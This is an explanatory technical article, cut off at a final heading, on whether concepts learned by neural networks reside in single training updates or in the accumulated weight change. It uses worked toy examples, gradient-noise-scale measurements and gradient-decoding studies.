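# Is a learned concept located in single training steps or in the accumulated weight change?

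## What is a training update, and what would it mean for a concept to be in one?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To set the weights, a training program gives the network a small batch of examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, shifts every weight slightly in a direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats with a new batch. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published a precursor of this procedure in 1951, and the language models behind today's chatbots are still trained with a version of it.

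By the end of training, a network can usually handle far more than the examples it saw. A language model may have learned grammatical gender, how to carry a digit in addition, or a habit of refusing dangerous requests. Each of these is a concept, meaning a property that many different inputs or behaviours share, rather than a single memorised sentence. Training changes only the weights, so the concept must have come from those changes. It is much less clear whether it came from a particular step or exists only in the total change over several hundred thousand steps. The answer matters to anyone who wants to trace a behaviour to the data that produced it, or to remove that behaviour.

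### One step with two weights

Suppose a model predicts a grocery bill from the number of apples and pears on the receipt. It has two weights, a price for each fruit, and computes bill = w₁ × apples + w₂ × pears. Each fruit actually costs 2, but the model starts with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. Here we can use half the square of the error, where the error is the predicted bill minus the true bill. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. For this loss, each number is the error times the quantity of that weight's fruit on the receipt. Two receipts form the minibatch, the small set of examples used for one training step.

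| Receipt | Predicted bill | True bill | Error | Gradient (apple, pear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 apple | 1 | 2 | −1 | (−1, 0) |
| 1 apple, 1 pear | 1 | 4 | −3 | (−3, −3) |
| Average | | | | (−2, −1.5) |

The first two gradients in the table are per-example gradients. The apple receipt contains no information about the price of pears, so its gradient is zero for the pear weight. The mixed receipt doesn't show which fruit is underpriced, so its gradient pushes both weights equally. The average of these two gradients is the minibatch gradient, which points in a different direction from either of them.

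Training moves the weights against the gradient, and the learning rate scales the step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update is (+0.2, +0.15), which changes the weights to 1.2 and 0.15 and lowers the average loss from 2.5 to about 1.92. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) give the general rule that the new weight equals the old weight minus the learning rate times that weight's entry in the gradient. They also point out a feedback loop, in which every update changes later gradients because the gradient depends on the current values of all the weights. In the grocery model, the same two receipts now give a gradient of (−1.725, −1.325).

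### From gradient to update

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates. The rule above, which uses the gradient directly, is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Large models mostly use something more elaborate. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. Adam, an optimizer from 2014, keeps that average and also divides each weight's share by a running estimate of how large its gradients usually are. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, give the equations, with g for the gradient, η for the learning rate and ε for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

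m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

w_t = w_{t−1} − η m_t / (√v_t + ε)

At the common setting of β₁ = 0.9, the current gradient contributes a tenth of the average m, and older gradients contribute the rest. AdamW, a popular variant, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of what the batch contains.

In the first step of the grocery model, Adam (with its usual correction for running averages that start at zero) divides each gradient entry by its own size, so it moves both weights by 0.1. SGD moved them by 0.2 and 0.15 using the same data and gradient. The two rules diverge further in later steps because Adam's running averages include gradients from earlier batches. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) isolated the effect of these averages by comparing pairs of runs that differed in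 one gradient and shared every later batch. The altered minibatch affected the loss through later updates as well as through its own.

A finding about gradients does not automatically apply to updates, and confusing the two can lead to large errors. Ding and colleagues computed scores for how much each training example had contributed to a model. Scores that assumed SGD had a correlation of about 0.11 with the true contributions under Adam, although the same paper also reports a correlation of 0.74 between SGD-based scores and measured changes in performance. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) puts optimizer mismatch first among the errors that come from a method's configuration. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes newer methods as scoring the update that an example induces instead of its raw gradient.

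Real training steps also use a lot of text. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual batch for a language model at one to ten million tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. No single processor can hold that much, so engineers run the batch through in pieces, add up the gradients and change the weights once at the end. They often call one of those pieces a "minibatch", but here "batch" means the whole set used for one update. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives a batch of 100.6 million tokens. Avesani and colleagues estimate Dante's *Divine Comedy* at 125,000 tokens, so one such batch is about as long as 800 copies of the poem.

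All this text changes the weights very little in one step. DeepSeek trained most of its weight matrices with Muon, another optimizer with momentum. It rescaled every update matrix to a typical entry of 0.18, then applied a learning rate that peaked at 0.00026. At that peak, a typical weight moved by about 0.00005 per step. Because of the rescaling, a batch with large gradients moved the weights no further than a batch with small ones. Gradient noise determines how much of the movement reflects a regularity in the data and how much reflects which texts happened to be in the batch.

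### The total and the path

The total weight change is the final weights minus the starting weights. For a model that someone has fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular purpose, it also goes by the name of task vector. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) calls it the displacement and states the identity on which the whole dispute rests:

final weights − starting weights = update 1 + update 2 + … + update T

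With any optimizer, the accumulated weight change is by definition the sum of the updates, but it is not the sum of the raw gradients. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured how well the leading direction of one layer's weight matrix lines up with that of the next layer. In one network trained with Adam, the summed updates scored 0.965 on this measure and the summed raw gradients about 0.85, so some of the alignment came from the optimizer's processing.

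The accumulated weight change is the sum of the updates from each training step. One reading of this identity is that everything in the sum came from the steps. *Multimodal View Training* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of fine-tuning, that the accumulated change at every point in training is a weighted combination of the training examples' gradients.

Yet a sum of updates can have a pattern that no single update has. If the grocery model keeps training with SGD on the same two receipts, its weights settle at 2 and 2, so they now encode the small general fact that apples and pears cost the same. The total change is (+1, +2), but the first update was (+0.2, +0.15), which widened the gap between the two prices from 1 to 1.05. The gap keeps widening for eight steps before it starts to shrink, and no later step shrinks it by more than 0.02. Meanwhile, the apple price climbs to about 2.33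 and then falls back to 2. Someone who looked only at the early updates would conclude that the model was learning that apples cost more than pears.

A trajectory is the ordered sequence of weights a model passes through during training, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point on it. Trajectories can be hundreds of thousands of updates long. DeepSeek trained on 45 trillion tokens, or roughly 447,000 updates at its batch size. *How2Everything* (2026) lists checkpoints of OLMo 3, a 32-billion-weight model, up to step 579,120 of its main training phase. Performance does not always improve steadily during training. On that paper's test of writing how-to instructions, the older OLMo 2 model of the same size scored 12.29 at step 72,000, 10.86 at step 145,000 and 12.53 at step 289,000.

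The order of the updates also matters. Stein and Raidl cite experiments by Yoshua Bengio and co-workers, who trained an image classifier on simple shapes before more varied ones and found that the timing of the switch affected how well it did on new images. Each update in the sum came from a gradient taken at the weights that earlier updates had produced, so the updates are not independent and can't be shuffled or swapped.

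### Four tests

Showing that a concept is located in a weight change, whether one update or the total, is very similar to a problem neuroscientists have faced with memory. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reviews the criteria that Martin and co-workers proposed for the claim that synapses, the connections between nerve cells, store memories. Learning should produce a detectable change in the synapses, and making the same change in an untrained animal should create the memory. Blocking the change should prevent learning, and undoing it should erase what the animal had learned. A review of memory traces, *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory*, adds that the cells should respond selectively to one distinct memory.

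Carried over to networks, these criteria become four tests:

- Reading: from the weight change alone, an observer can tell which concept the model has acquired.
- Production: adding the change to a model without the concept gives it the concept.
- Removal: taking the relevant part of the change away prevents the concept.
- Specificity: the change affects this concept and leaves other abilities as they were.

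Passing only one of these tests is weak evidence. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of attention heads (the parts of a language model that carry information between words), explains why. A simple classifier may be able to read information at a site even if the model doesn't use it there, and deleting a component may damage a behaviour without showing what the component carried. Deleting a large random portion of the weights would wreck most concepts, but this wouldn't show that they were all located in that portion.

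Production and removal tests can also give different results. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) ran both on models that answer questions about pictures, intervening on internal activity rather than weights. In one setting, restoring selected components while the model was given a plain grey image recovered about 85% of the answers. The components were both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases, presumably because the model often had another route to the same answer. For brains, Abraham and colleagues report a great deal of evidence from blocking synaptic change but very little that anyone can create a memory by imitating it. Production is easier to test in networks because an experimenter can add any weight change exactly.

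In the grocery model, whether a change produces equal prices depends on the starting point. The change (+1, +2) makes the prices equal if they start at 1 and 0, but gives 1 and 2 if they both start at 0. An update can also be removed in two ways, which match the neuroscientists' blocking and undoing. Skipping the first update during training still leaves the prices at 2 and 2, because later steps make up for it. Subtracting the same update after training changes the prices to 1.8 and 1.85, which are no longer equal. Since the same step can look dispensable or essential depending on the method, a removal experiment means little unless we know which one it used.

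Experimenters most easily forget to test for specificity, which can be a demanding test. Abraham and colleagues describe work on two memories that shared some nerve cells, in which strengthening or weakening the synapses of one memory left the other intact. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) sets a similar criterion for artificial networks. Removing one constituent of a composite concept should leave an empty slot and keep the other constituents in place.

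### Three positions

One position treats the single training step as a meaningful unit. The boldest recent version is ReGrad, a method Su, Kang and colleagues (2026) present in *Retrievable Gradients*. They compute one gradient for each short passage of text and store it as a "knowledge atom". To answer a question, they add up the gradients of the relevant passages, apply the sum to a small set of added weights, and undo the change afterward. The gradients can be added because they are all computed from the same weights, unlike the successive steps of a training run. With a small Llama model, the method averaged 59.24 over nine question sets, against 51.35 for a fine-tuned model that answered without any documents. Su and colleagues caution that a raw gradient mostly improves the model's ability to reproduce the passage word for word, so they first had to train the starting weights until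 one step became useful for answering questions. Their atoms also hold facts from a document rather than abstract concepts.

On the opposite view, only the accumulated change can contain a concept. Each step depends on its own batch and the current weights, and much of what it does may be noise or a detour that later steps reverse, like the early rise in the apple price. Asking which step holds the concept would then be like asking which brushstroke holds the likeness in a portrait. Someone who takes this view can accept that every part of the total came from some step, while claiming that reading, production, removal and specificity could succeed only with the total, or with the change over a long stretch of training.

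The remaining position is that a concept is located in a direction that recurs across many steps. Each update would include a small movement in that direction, mixed with much larger movements that vary from batch to batch and mostly average out. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* gives a structural example, though it concerns how layers line up and not a concept. The alignment between neighbouring layers was 0.95 in the first gradient, before any update, but in the weights it started at 0.04 and rose to 0.96 as many training steps accumulated.

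These positions predict different things. If single steps are the unit, one well-chosen update should pass the four tests on its own. If only the total change is the unit, no single update should pass them, and the parts of the updates that matter need not have anything in common. If the unit is a recurring direction, deleting just that direction from every update should prevent the model from learning the concept, while deleting a random half of the steps should only delay it.

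## How much of a minibatch update is signal?

The true gradient is the average gradient over all training examples at the current weights. Computing it would mean running the whole dataset through the network before every step, so training estimates it from a minibatch. The part of the minibatch gradient that agrees with the true gradient is signal, and the rest is noise that depends on which examples are in the batch.

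Noise in this statistical sense can still be informative. If a batch contains an unusual amount of poetry, its gradient favors predicting poetry more than the full dataset's gradient does, and that difference counts as noise. A rare concept contributes little to the true gradient, so when several examples of it appear in one batch, most of their effect on that batch's gradient also counts as noise.

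### The gradient noise scale

Write G for the true gradient and |G| for its length. Each per-example gradient equals G plus a deviation, and the deviations average to zero over the dataset. Let S be the average squared length of a deviation, which is the same as adding up the variance of every weight's entry. When a batch contains B randomly chosen examples, their deviations partly cancel, and averaging divides the variance by B:

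expected squared length of the minibatch gradient = |G|² + S/B

The signal contributes |G|² and the noise S/B. The two are equal when B = S/|G|², and this batch size is the gradient noise scale, B_noise. The part of the minibatch gradient that lies along G has a length of about |G|, so dividing by the typical length of the whole gives the cosine similarity with the true gradient:

cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + B_noise/B)

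The gradients of two independent batches are less aligned with each other than either is with the true gradient, because each has its own noise. Their typical cosine is the square of the cosine given above between a batch gradient and the true gradient.

| Batch size | Cosine with the true gradient | Cosine between two batches |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of the noise scale | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Equal to the noise scale | 0.71 | 0.50 |
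| Ten times the noise scale | 0.95 | 0.91 |

In a network with a million weights, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.001. A small batch whose gradient has a cosine of 0.10 with the true gradient is therefore aligned with it far more than chance would explain, although 99% of the batch gradient's squared length is still noise.

The noise scale in this form comes from McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei's *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). Under simplifying assumptions, they found that the best possible step from a batch of size B achieves 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the reduction in loss that the true gradient would allow. When B is a hundredth of the noise scale, that fraction is about 1%, so it takes roughly a hundred steps to match one noise-free step. They wrote that in this regime "the individual updates to the parameters won't be very helpful", although many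 updates together average out the noise and move the weights in the right direction.

The grocery model shows why noise tends to grow during training. At the first step, both receipts push prices up, so the noise scale is only 0.52 receipts and even one receipt gives more signal than noise. Later, the apple price is too high and the pear price too low, so the apple receipt pushes the apple price down while the mixed receipt pushes it up, and the noise scale settles at about 5.7 receipts. For an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, McCandlish and colleagues measured noise scales between 2,000 and 100,000 images in the main phase of training, and up to millions at the very end.

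Some of this growth may have little to do with what the model has learned. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) took language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights and, without training them, moved the weights random distances from their starting values. Gradient noise grew with the distance.

### Measurements on language models

The noise scale can be estimated without computing every per-example gradient. Measuring the average squared length of the gradient at two batch sizes gives two equations, which can be solved for |G|² and S. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* for saved checkpoints of two open language models, OLMo 1B and 7B. They used batches of 1 and 64 documents and averaged over 4,096 batches of text that the models hadn't seen.

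One question is whether the noise scale predicts the critical batch size, the point beyond which larger batches save too few training steps to justify the extra examples. In the original definition, training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale predicted it to within an order of magnitude on tasks whose critical batch sizes ranged from 20 to over 10 million.

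Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly. From each checkpoint they started several copies of the run with different batch sizes, adjusted the learning rates to match, and trained each copy on 2 billion tokens. They took the critical batch size to be the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes. Over training, the critical batch size began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and in the 7B model it followed a different course over training.

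This failed as a prediction of the critical batch size, but a small noise scale means that the gradient has little noise. If the noise scale were about 41 documents, two orders of magnitude below 4,096, the gradient from a batch of 1,024 documents (the base size in these experiments) would have a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the true gradient.

Gradients were noisier in a newer dataset. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 433 training runs, including 178 of language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights, each trained on 20 billion tokens. It compares the gradient on each processor with the average across processors during training. In well-tuned language model runs, the noise scale ended between half a million and a million tokens. At a noise scale of a million tokens, the smallest batches in the study (about 33,000 tokens) would have a cosine of 0.18 with the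 true gradient, and the largest (about 2.1 million) a cosine of 0.82.

Aach and colleagues also found that the noise scale underestimates the critical batch size for language models, though by much less than a factor of a hundred, and tends to overestimate it for image classification. They point out that Merrill and colleagues tested whether the loss recovers after a change of batch size, which is closer to measuring the largest batch that training can tolerate. This difference in method explains part of the disagreement about critical batch size, but not why the noise scales differ. Even 41 OLMo documents contain only about 170,000 tokens, and one would expect the larger OLMo models, which were trained for much longer, to have the higher noise scale.

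The measured noise scale also depends on the settings of the run. In *OpenGNS*, raising the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed it by nearly a factor of ten, with the same model and data. Well-tuned runs agreed much better, and models of different sizes had similar noise scales at the same loss. It seems safest to treat any single figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate. DeepSeek's batch of 100.6 million tokens is a hundred times the highest *OpenGNS* values for language models. Those values would put its cosine above 0.99, but DeepSeek's model is much larger and has a lower loss, so its noise scale is probably higher.

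The critical batch size is an even less direct guide to noise because it depends on how training uses the gradient. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, found much larger critical batch sizes with Adam than with SGD. The original relation between steps and data can also fail when the learning rate is constant. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models of up to a billion weights at a constant learning rate. Larger batches needed more data to reach a modest loss, as the theory predicts, but less data to reach a low one.

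In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task and training favours those that score well, so an update depends on the randomness of the attempts as well as that of the batch. *GradAlign* (2026) estimated how similar the gradients from different mathematics problems were, then repeated the estimate with fresh attempts by the same 1.5-billion-weight model. The correlation between the two sets of similarity scores was 0.30 with 32 attempts per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. A gradient from a handful of attempts at one problem is therefore a poor estimate even of that problem's average gradient.

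### The signal for one concept

A concept may be much clearer or much fainter than the gradient as a whole. Suppose it corresponds to one direction in the space of weights, and every example that involves it pushes along that direction with strength a. Unrelated examples also push along the direction, some forwards and some backwards, with a typical size of σ. If k of the B examples in a batch involve the concept, then:

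average push = ka/B

noise along the direction = σ/√B

ratio of push to noise = ka/(σ√B)

The effect of a larger batch depends on whether k grows too. The table sets a equal to σ, so an example of the concept contributes about as much to the update as any other example.

| Batch size | Ratio if one example has the concept | Ratio if 1% of examples have it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
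| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10 |

Averaging gradients over a minibatch dilutes any signal found in only one example. In a batch of 2,048, a single passage has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.02. If a fixed share of the examples contain a concept, its ratio rises with batch size, because its contribution to the average stays the same while the noise shrinks. Large batches therefore favour general patterns over individual facts, at least within a single step.

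Rare concepts, however, need much larger batches. If a share p of the examples involve the concept, its push equals the noise at a batch size of (σ/pa)², which works as a noise scale for that one concept. At 1%, this batch size is 10,000 examples. A concept ten times rarer needs a batch a hundred times larger, and one that appears in a single text out of 10,000 needs 100 million texts, far more than any batch contains. A small batch usually has no example of such a concept. Even at 1%, more than a third of random batches of 100 have none.

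The noise scale of the whole gradient doesn't show any of this, because it adds up signal and noise over all the weights. McCandlish and colleagues caution that different components of the gradient "can have very different noise scales". For example, a network might have a million weights, with examples agreeing about only one. The per-example gradients have a mean of 1 for that weight and 0 for every other weight, with a standard deviation of 1 for all of them. The noise scale is then a million examples, and the gradient from a batch of ten has a cosine of 0.003 with the true gradient. But for the weight that examples agree about, the signal in that batch is more than three times the noise, so the gradient almost always has the right sign.

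Someone who already knew which weight mattered could read the concept from that batch by checking that weight, and would rarely be wrong. Anyone else would find about 1,600 other weights with entries at least as large by chance, which is one reason to study per-example gradients before averaging them.

Language models probably have the opposite problem more often. Nearly all text shares common words and basic grammar, which can make the whole gradient look like mostly signal even when a rare concept's contribution is lost in noise. In the OLMo example above, the gradient from a batch of 1,024 documents had a cosine of 0.98 with the true gradient. In the same batch, a concept found in one out of 10,000 documents would have a push-to-noise ratio of about 0.003. A high cosine shows that the step is a good estimate of the average gradient, which may have very little to do with the concept.

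### Do shared directions become general knowledge?

The dilution calculation suggests why training finds general patterns. *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) illustrates the idea with two training examples. The loss on each can be reduced equally well in two ways, one specific to that example and one that both share. Adding their gradients doubles the shared part and leaves the individual parts unchanged, so the weights change most in the direction that helps both. According to the coherent gradients hypothesis, networks generalise because this reinforcement happens throughout training, and they memorise when the examples have nothing in common.

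Chatterjee tested this on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Scrambling some of the labels should make examples less alike, and the networks did learn mislabelled digits more slowly than correctly labelled ones. In a more telling experiment, Chatterjee changed the training rule to clip the most extreme of the hundred per-example gradients in each batch, separately for every weight, so that a few examples could not dominate the update. With a quarter of the labels scrambled, about 77.5% were still correct. When the rule clipped at least two values at each end, training accuracy never rose above that share, whereas with ordinary training the network eventually memorised every label. Heavy clipping also prevented the network from learning some of the correctly labelled examples.

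In effect, this experiment tests what happens when one kind of direction is removed from the updates. Limiting the parts of the update that came from a few examples prevented memorisation and preserved most of the general skill, though the test was small. Chatterjee also tracked how much the two groups of examples contributed to the fall in loss, using 400 examples and 600 weights, and described the difference in the first ten steps as somewhat significant but "not overwhelmingly so".

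*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) measures how well per-example gradients agree by dividing the squared length of the true gradient by the average squared length of a per-example gradient. This measure, called coherence, equals 1/(1 + B_noise) in the notation used here, so higher coherence means a lower noise scale. Multiplying coherence by the number of examples gives an estimate of how many examples a step on one of them helps, including that one. For a network learning ImageNet, the estimate was about 20 out of 50,000 while the loss was falling, with a peak of around 40. Those figures imply noise scales of roughly 2,500 and 1,250 images, near the bottom of the range that McCandlish and colleagues had measured on the same dataset.

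The results for a second network, AlexNet, fit the hypothesis less well. Its coherence became surprisingly high on random images, where there was nothing general to learn. Chatterjee and Zielinski traced this to the later layers and found that coherence in the first few layers was low, as the hypothesis predicts. They attribute the mismatch to the measure, which averages over the whole network. That is plausible, but they identified the relevant layers after seeing the result, so the explanation is weaker than a prediction would have been. They also prove a limit on the gap between training and test loss that tightens as coherence increases, but they call it "extremely loose".

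Critics have found the link between alignment and generalisation less simple than the two-example case suggests. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes a 2020 follow-up study that called it "complicated". It adds that once a network classifies the ordinary examples correctly, a small set of difficult ones strongly influences the gradient, so late in training the strongest direction may no longer be the one shared by the most examples.

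A recent experiment supports the narrower claim that a group of examples gets its influence from agreement in direction. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) studied training with steps so large that it is nearly unstable along the steepest direction of the loss. Under these conditions, a group of examples set apart from the rest of the data had a learning advantage. The advantage collapsed when the experimenters kept the size of the displacement but gave each example its own random direction, which would not happen if only the size of the gradients mattered.

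None of these experiments followed a named abstract concept, and the gradient directions that examples share can reflect superficial similarities. Chatterjee notes that a network with random weights treats two images as similar if they differ in the brightness of a few pixels, but not if one is a shifted copy of the other. The network learns which similarities matter for the task only as training proceeds. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that gradient alignment in language models also changed between checkpoints, with some measurements becoming negative. Examples of an abstract concept may therefore have no common direction in early gradients, however large the batch, because the network can't yet represent what they have in common.

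### Momentum mixes the batches

So far we have treated each step as the product of one batch. With momentum, a step follows a running average of batch gradients. At β = 0.9, each batch counts for nine tenths as much as the one after it, and the latest ten account for 65% of the average. Researchers usually describe the effective window as 1/(1 − β), which is ten batches here.

Older batches still contribute a little, so the average suppresses noise as well as a plain average of 19 batches would, provided the true gradient barely changes over those batches. At a batch size of one hundredth of the noise scale, this raises the cosine with the true gradient from 0.10 to about 0.40. For a concept that appears steadily in every batch, the averaging also raises the ratio of push to noise by a factor of √19, or about 4.4.

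Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later*, tested this filtering on a small language model. They froze the model partway through training, collected gradients from hundreds of minibatches, and applied momentum to them in order. As β increased, the weak directions in the gradient shrank more than the strong ones, and the result moved closer to the mean gradient. Because the weights were frozen, the true gradient stayed fixed, so the test leaves out an effect of real training, where older gradients become outdated as the weights change.

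The averaging is especially important for DeepSeek's optimizer, Muon, which gives every direction in an update matrix nearly the same strength. Doing this to a single batch's gradient would amplify faint noise to the level of the signal. Li and colleagues trained language models with momentum averaging applied before this equalising step, after it, or not at all. Averaging first gave the lowest validation loss.

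With momentum, skipping one update is a different experiment from deleting one batch from the data, because each update includes gradients from many earlier batches and each batch's gradient contributes to dozens of later updates.

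## What can be read out of a gradient?

A concept may contribute only weakly to one minibatch's gradient, but someone who knows which direction to check can still detect it. Several research groups have tried to decode gradients. Most computed them on a model that had already finished training and did not use them to update it. Their results show what information a training step could contain, which may differ from what the steps of a real run contained.

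### Reading the target word

In the grocery model, each receipt's gradient was its error multiplied by its quantities. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) used the same structure to interpret the gradients of language models.

A layer of a language model multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W to produce an output z = xW. After the model makes a prediction, the training program works backward from the loss and finds how fast the loss changes with each entry of z. This list of rates, δ, is the layer's error signal. Multiplying every entry of x by every entry of δ gives the gradient of W. A text of n tokens has one input and one error signal per token, and the gradient is the sum of their products:

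gradient of W = x₁ᵀδ₁ + x₂ᵀδ₂ + … + xₙᵀδₙ

Each product is a matrix of rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The sum therefore has a rank of at most n, so we can interpret it by looking at n pairs of vectors instead of millions of separate numbers. Katz and colleagues computed a separate gradient for each of 100 short factual prompts on trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 models. The rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5% of the time, except in the last layer, where it was 1. A pretraining batch has far more tokens than a weight matrix has rows, so the limit on the rank doesn't make the batch's gradient any simpler to interpret.

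Katz and colleagues used the logit lens to turn these vectors into words. The logit lens multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. In one example, they computed the gradient that would make GPT-2 complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris". The error signals projected to "Paris" at most layers and to related words such as "Macron" at some. The lower layers were harder to interpret.

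"Paris" appears because of how the error signal is calculated at the output. Each token's entry in that signal is its predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the target. If the model gave the target "Paris" a probability of 1% and "Chicago" 30%, their entries would be −0.99 and +0.30. Backpropagation through the output matrix multiplies each token's vector by its entry and adds the results. The entry for "Paris" is the largest in magnitude and is negative. Training moves against the gradient, so the step adds the vector for "Paris". Shortcut connections carry the same vector to earlier layers.

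Katz and colleagues call the resulting change "imprint and shift". The feed-forward part of each layer contains two matrices. The training step adds or subtracts copies of the current input in the first matrix, which changes how strongly the layer responds to similar inputs. It also shifts the output of the second matrix towards the target. For the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", the imprinted input projected to "team" in the model's vocabulary.

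This method reads something from a single gradient without learning from any others. But the experimenters chose the target word, and the loss puts it into the error signal, so "Paris" would show up near the output even in a network with random weights. "Macron" and "team" are more interesting, but they appear because earlier training had already given the model representations of related words and of its own input.

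Katz and colleagues also tested a way to edit GPT-2 XL without a backward pass. They added the product of the last token's input and the target's vector to one matrix. Across 1,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.4% of the time, up from 0.4% before the edit. On paraphrased prompts it succeeded only 41.6% of the time, compared with 71.9% for ROME, an established editing method that also changed other facts less. One simple change could therefore link an answer to a particular wording, but the link often did not survive rephrasing. Katz and colleagues caution that ordinary fine-tuning uses many prompts and many steps, and that Adam changes the rank of the update.

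### Words in a recorded training run

An exploratory experiment in 2023 examined the steps of a real training run. The researchers trained a three-layer language model on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using SGD with 20 passages per batch. At every step they saved the changes to the weights inside the layers and each passage's contribution to those changes. They left out the weights that convert words to vectors and back, which made up most of the model. The record covered about 292,000 contributions and took up 882 gigabytes.

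The researchers first compared each batch's update with the text in that batch and saw no relationship. The contributions of single passages were more useful, but only when pooled over the whole run. At each step, the researchers kept the 1,000 largest shifts, about 0.13% of the recorded weights. For each weight, they then gathered the passages that had caused these shifts and looked for words that were unusually common in them. Simple counts favored words like "the" and "of", while relative frequencies favored words that occurred only three or four times, so after trying several statistics they chose a rule that combined the two.

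The selected weights often belonged to the same neuron. One neuron in the last layer had shifted sharply on passages containing "war", "church" and "storm", and another on passages containing "season", "league" and "game". The researchers tested these links by setting a neuron's weights to zero and checking whether predictions changed. Among cases where the model predicted "war" before or after the intervention, 56% changed. In most of the examples, the model switched to "war" once the neuron was off, which suggests that the neuron had been suppressing the word. For "season" and the sports neuron, only 14% changed. The neurons' activity alone had not revealed either link.

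Switching off the "war" neuron also changed predictions of many unrelated words, including "film" at about the same rate as "war", so the effect was not specific. Of the 46 neurons the method selected, 23 had some connection to particular words, and all of those were in the last layer. Switching off a neuron also can't show that the large recorded shifts were the ones that mattered, because it deletes everything training had put there.

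The researchers mostly decoded individual words, although the sports neuron comes close to representing a topic. The failed comparison with whole batches may be the most useful result for locating concepts in steps. Twenty passages were enough to hide the connection between text and update, and both the model and the batch were far smaller than those used for modern language models.

### Reducing a gradient to one number

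Another approach is to choose a concept in advance and learn which part of the gradient corresponds to it. Drechsel and Herbold (*GRADIEND*, 2025) did this for gender, race and religion. For gender, they hid the pronoun in sentences such as "Alice explained the vision as best she could". They computed the gradient g₊ with "she" as the target and g₋ with "he" as the target. Subtracting g₋ from g₊ removes most of what they have in common, including much that depends on the rest of the sentence.

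A small network then compresses g₊ into a single number h, and uses h to predict the difference between the gradients:

h = tanh(w_e · g₊ + b_e)

predicted (g₊ − g₋) = h w_d + b_d

The lists w_e, w_d and b_d have one entry for each model weight the method covers, b_e is a single number, and tanh keeps h between −1 and 1. The difference g₊ − g₋ roughly reverses when the correct pronoun is "he" instead of "she". Since only one number can pass through, the network does best if h records which of the two cases it received. After training, h is near one end of its range for sentences about women and near the other end for sentences about men.

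Drechsel and Herbold applied this to seven finished models, the largest with 3 billion weights, and kept them fixed while training GRADIEND. Each training input was the average gradient of a batch of 32 prompts with the same target class, whereas an ordinary minibatch mixes the classes. Training took 23,653 steps for gender and 2,500 for each pair of races or religions. On test sentences, the correlation between h and the correct class averaged 0.98 for gender. For race and religion, it ranged from 0.71 to above 0.99, depending on the model and the pair. Some gender runs failed by giving both classes the same value, so Drechsel and Herbold trained three versions per model and kept the best.

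The trained encoder classifies a new gradient with one weighted sum, but it needed thousands of gradients to find the weights in that sum. A simplified calculation shows why. As before, an example of the concept pushes along one direction with strength a, and the noise has a typical size of σ, here along every direction in a model with n weights. We can estimate the concept's direction by averaging the gradients of m examples that contain it. The estimate then has this cosine similarity with the true direction:

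cosine = 1/√(1 + nσ²/(ma²))

The signal-to-noise ratio of a new gradient, measured along the estimated direction, is a/σ times that cosine. The table uses a million weights and a push three times as strong as the noise.

| Examples used to learn the direction | Cosine with the true direction | Signal-to-noise ratio for one new gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
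| 100,000 | 0.69 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.95 | 2.8 |

A single gradient is not enough to distinguish the concept's direction from the others. Once the direction is known from many examples, one new gradient is usually enough to tell whether the concept is present. GRADIEND needs fewer examples than the table suggests, because subtracting paired gradients cancels much of the noise. Its accuracy shows that one gradient can be classified by concept after the direction has been learned from many, which is a much weaker result than finding the concept from one gradient alone.

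### A concept or a pair of words?

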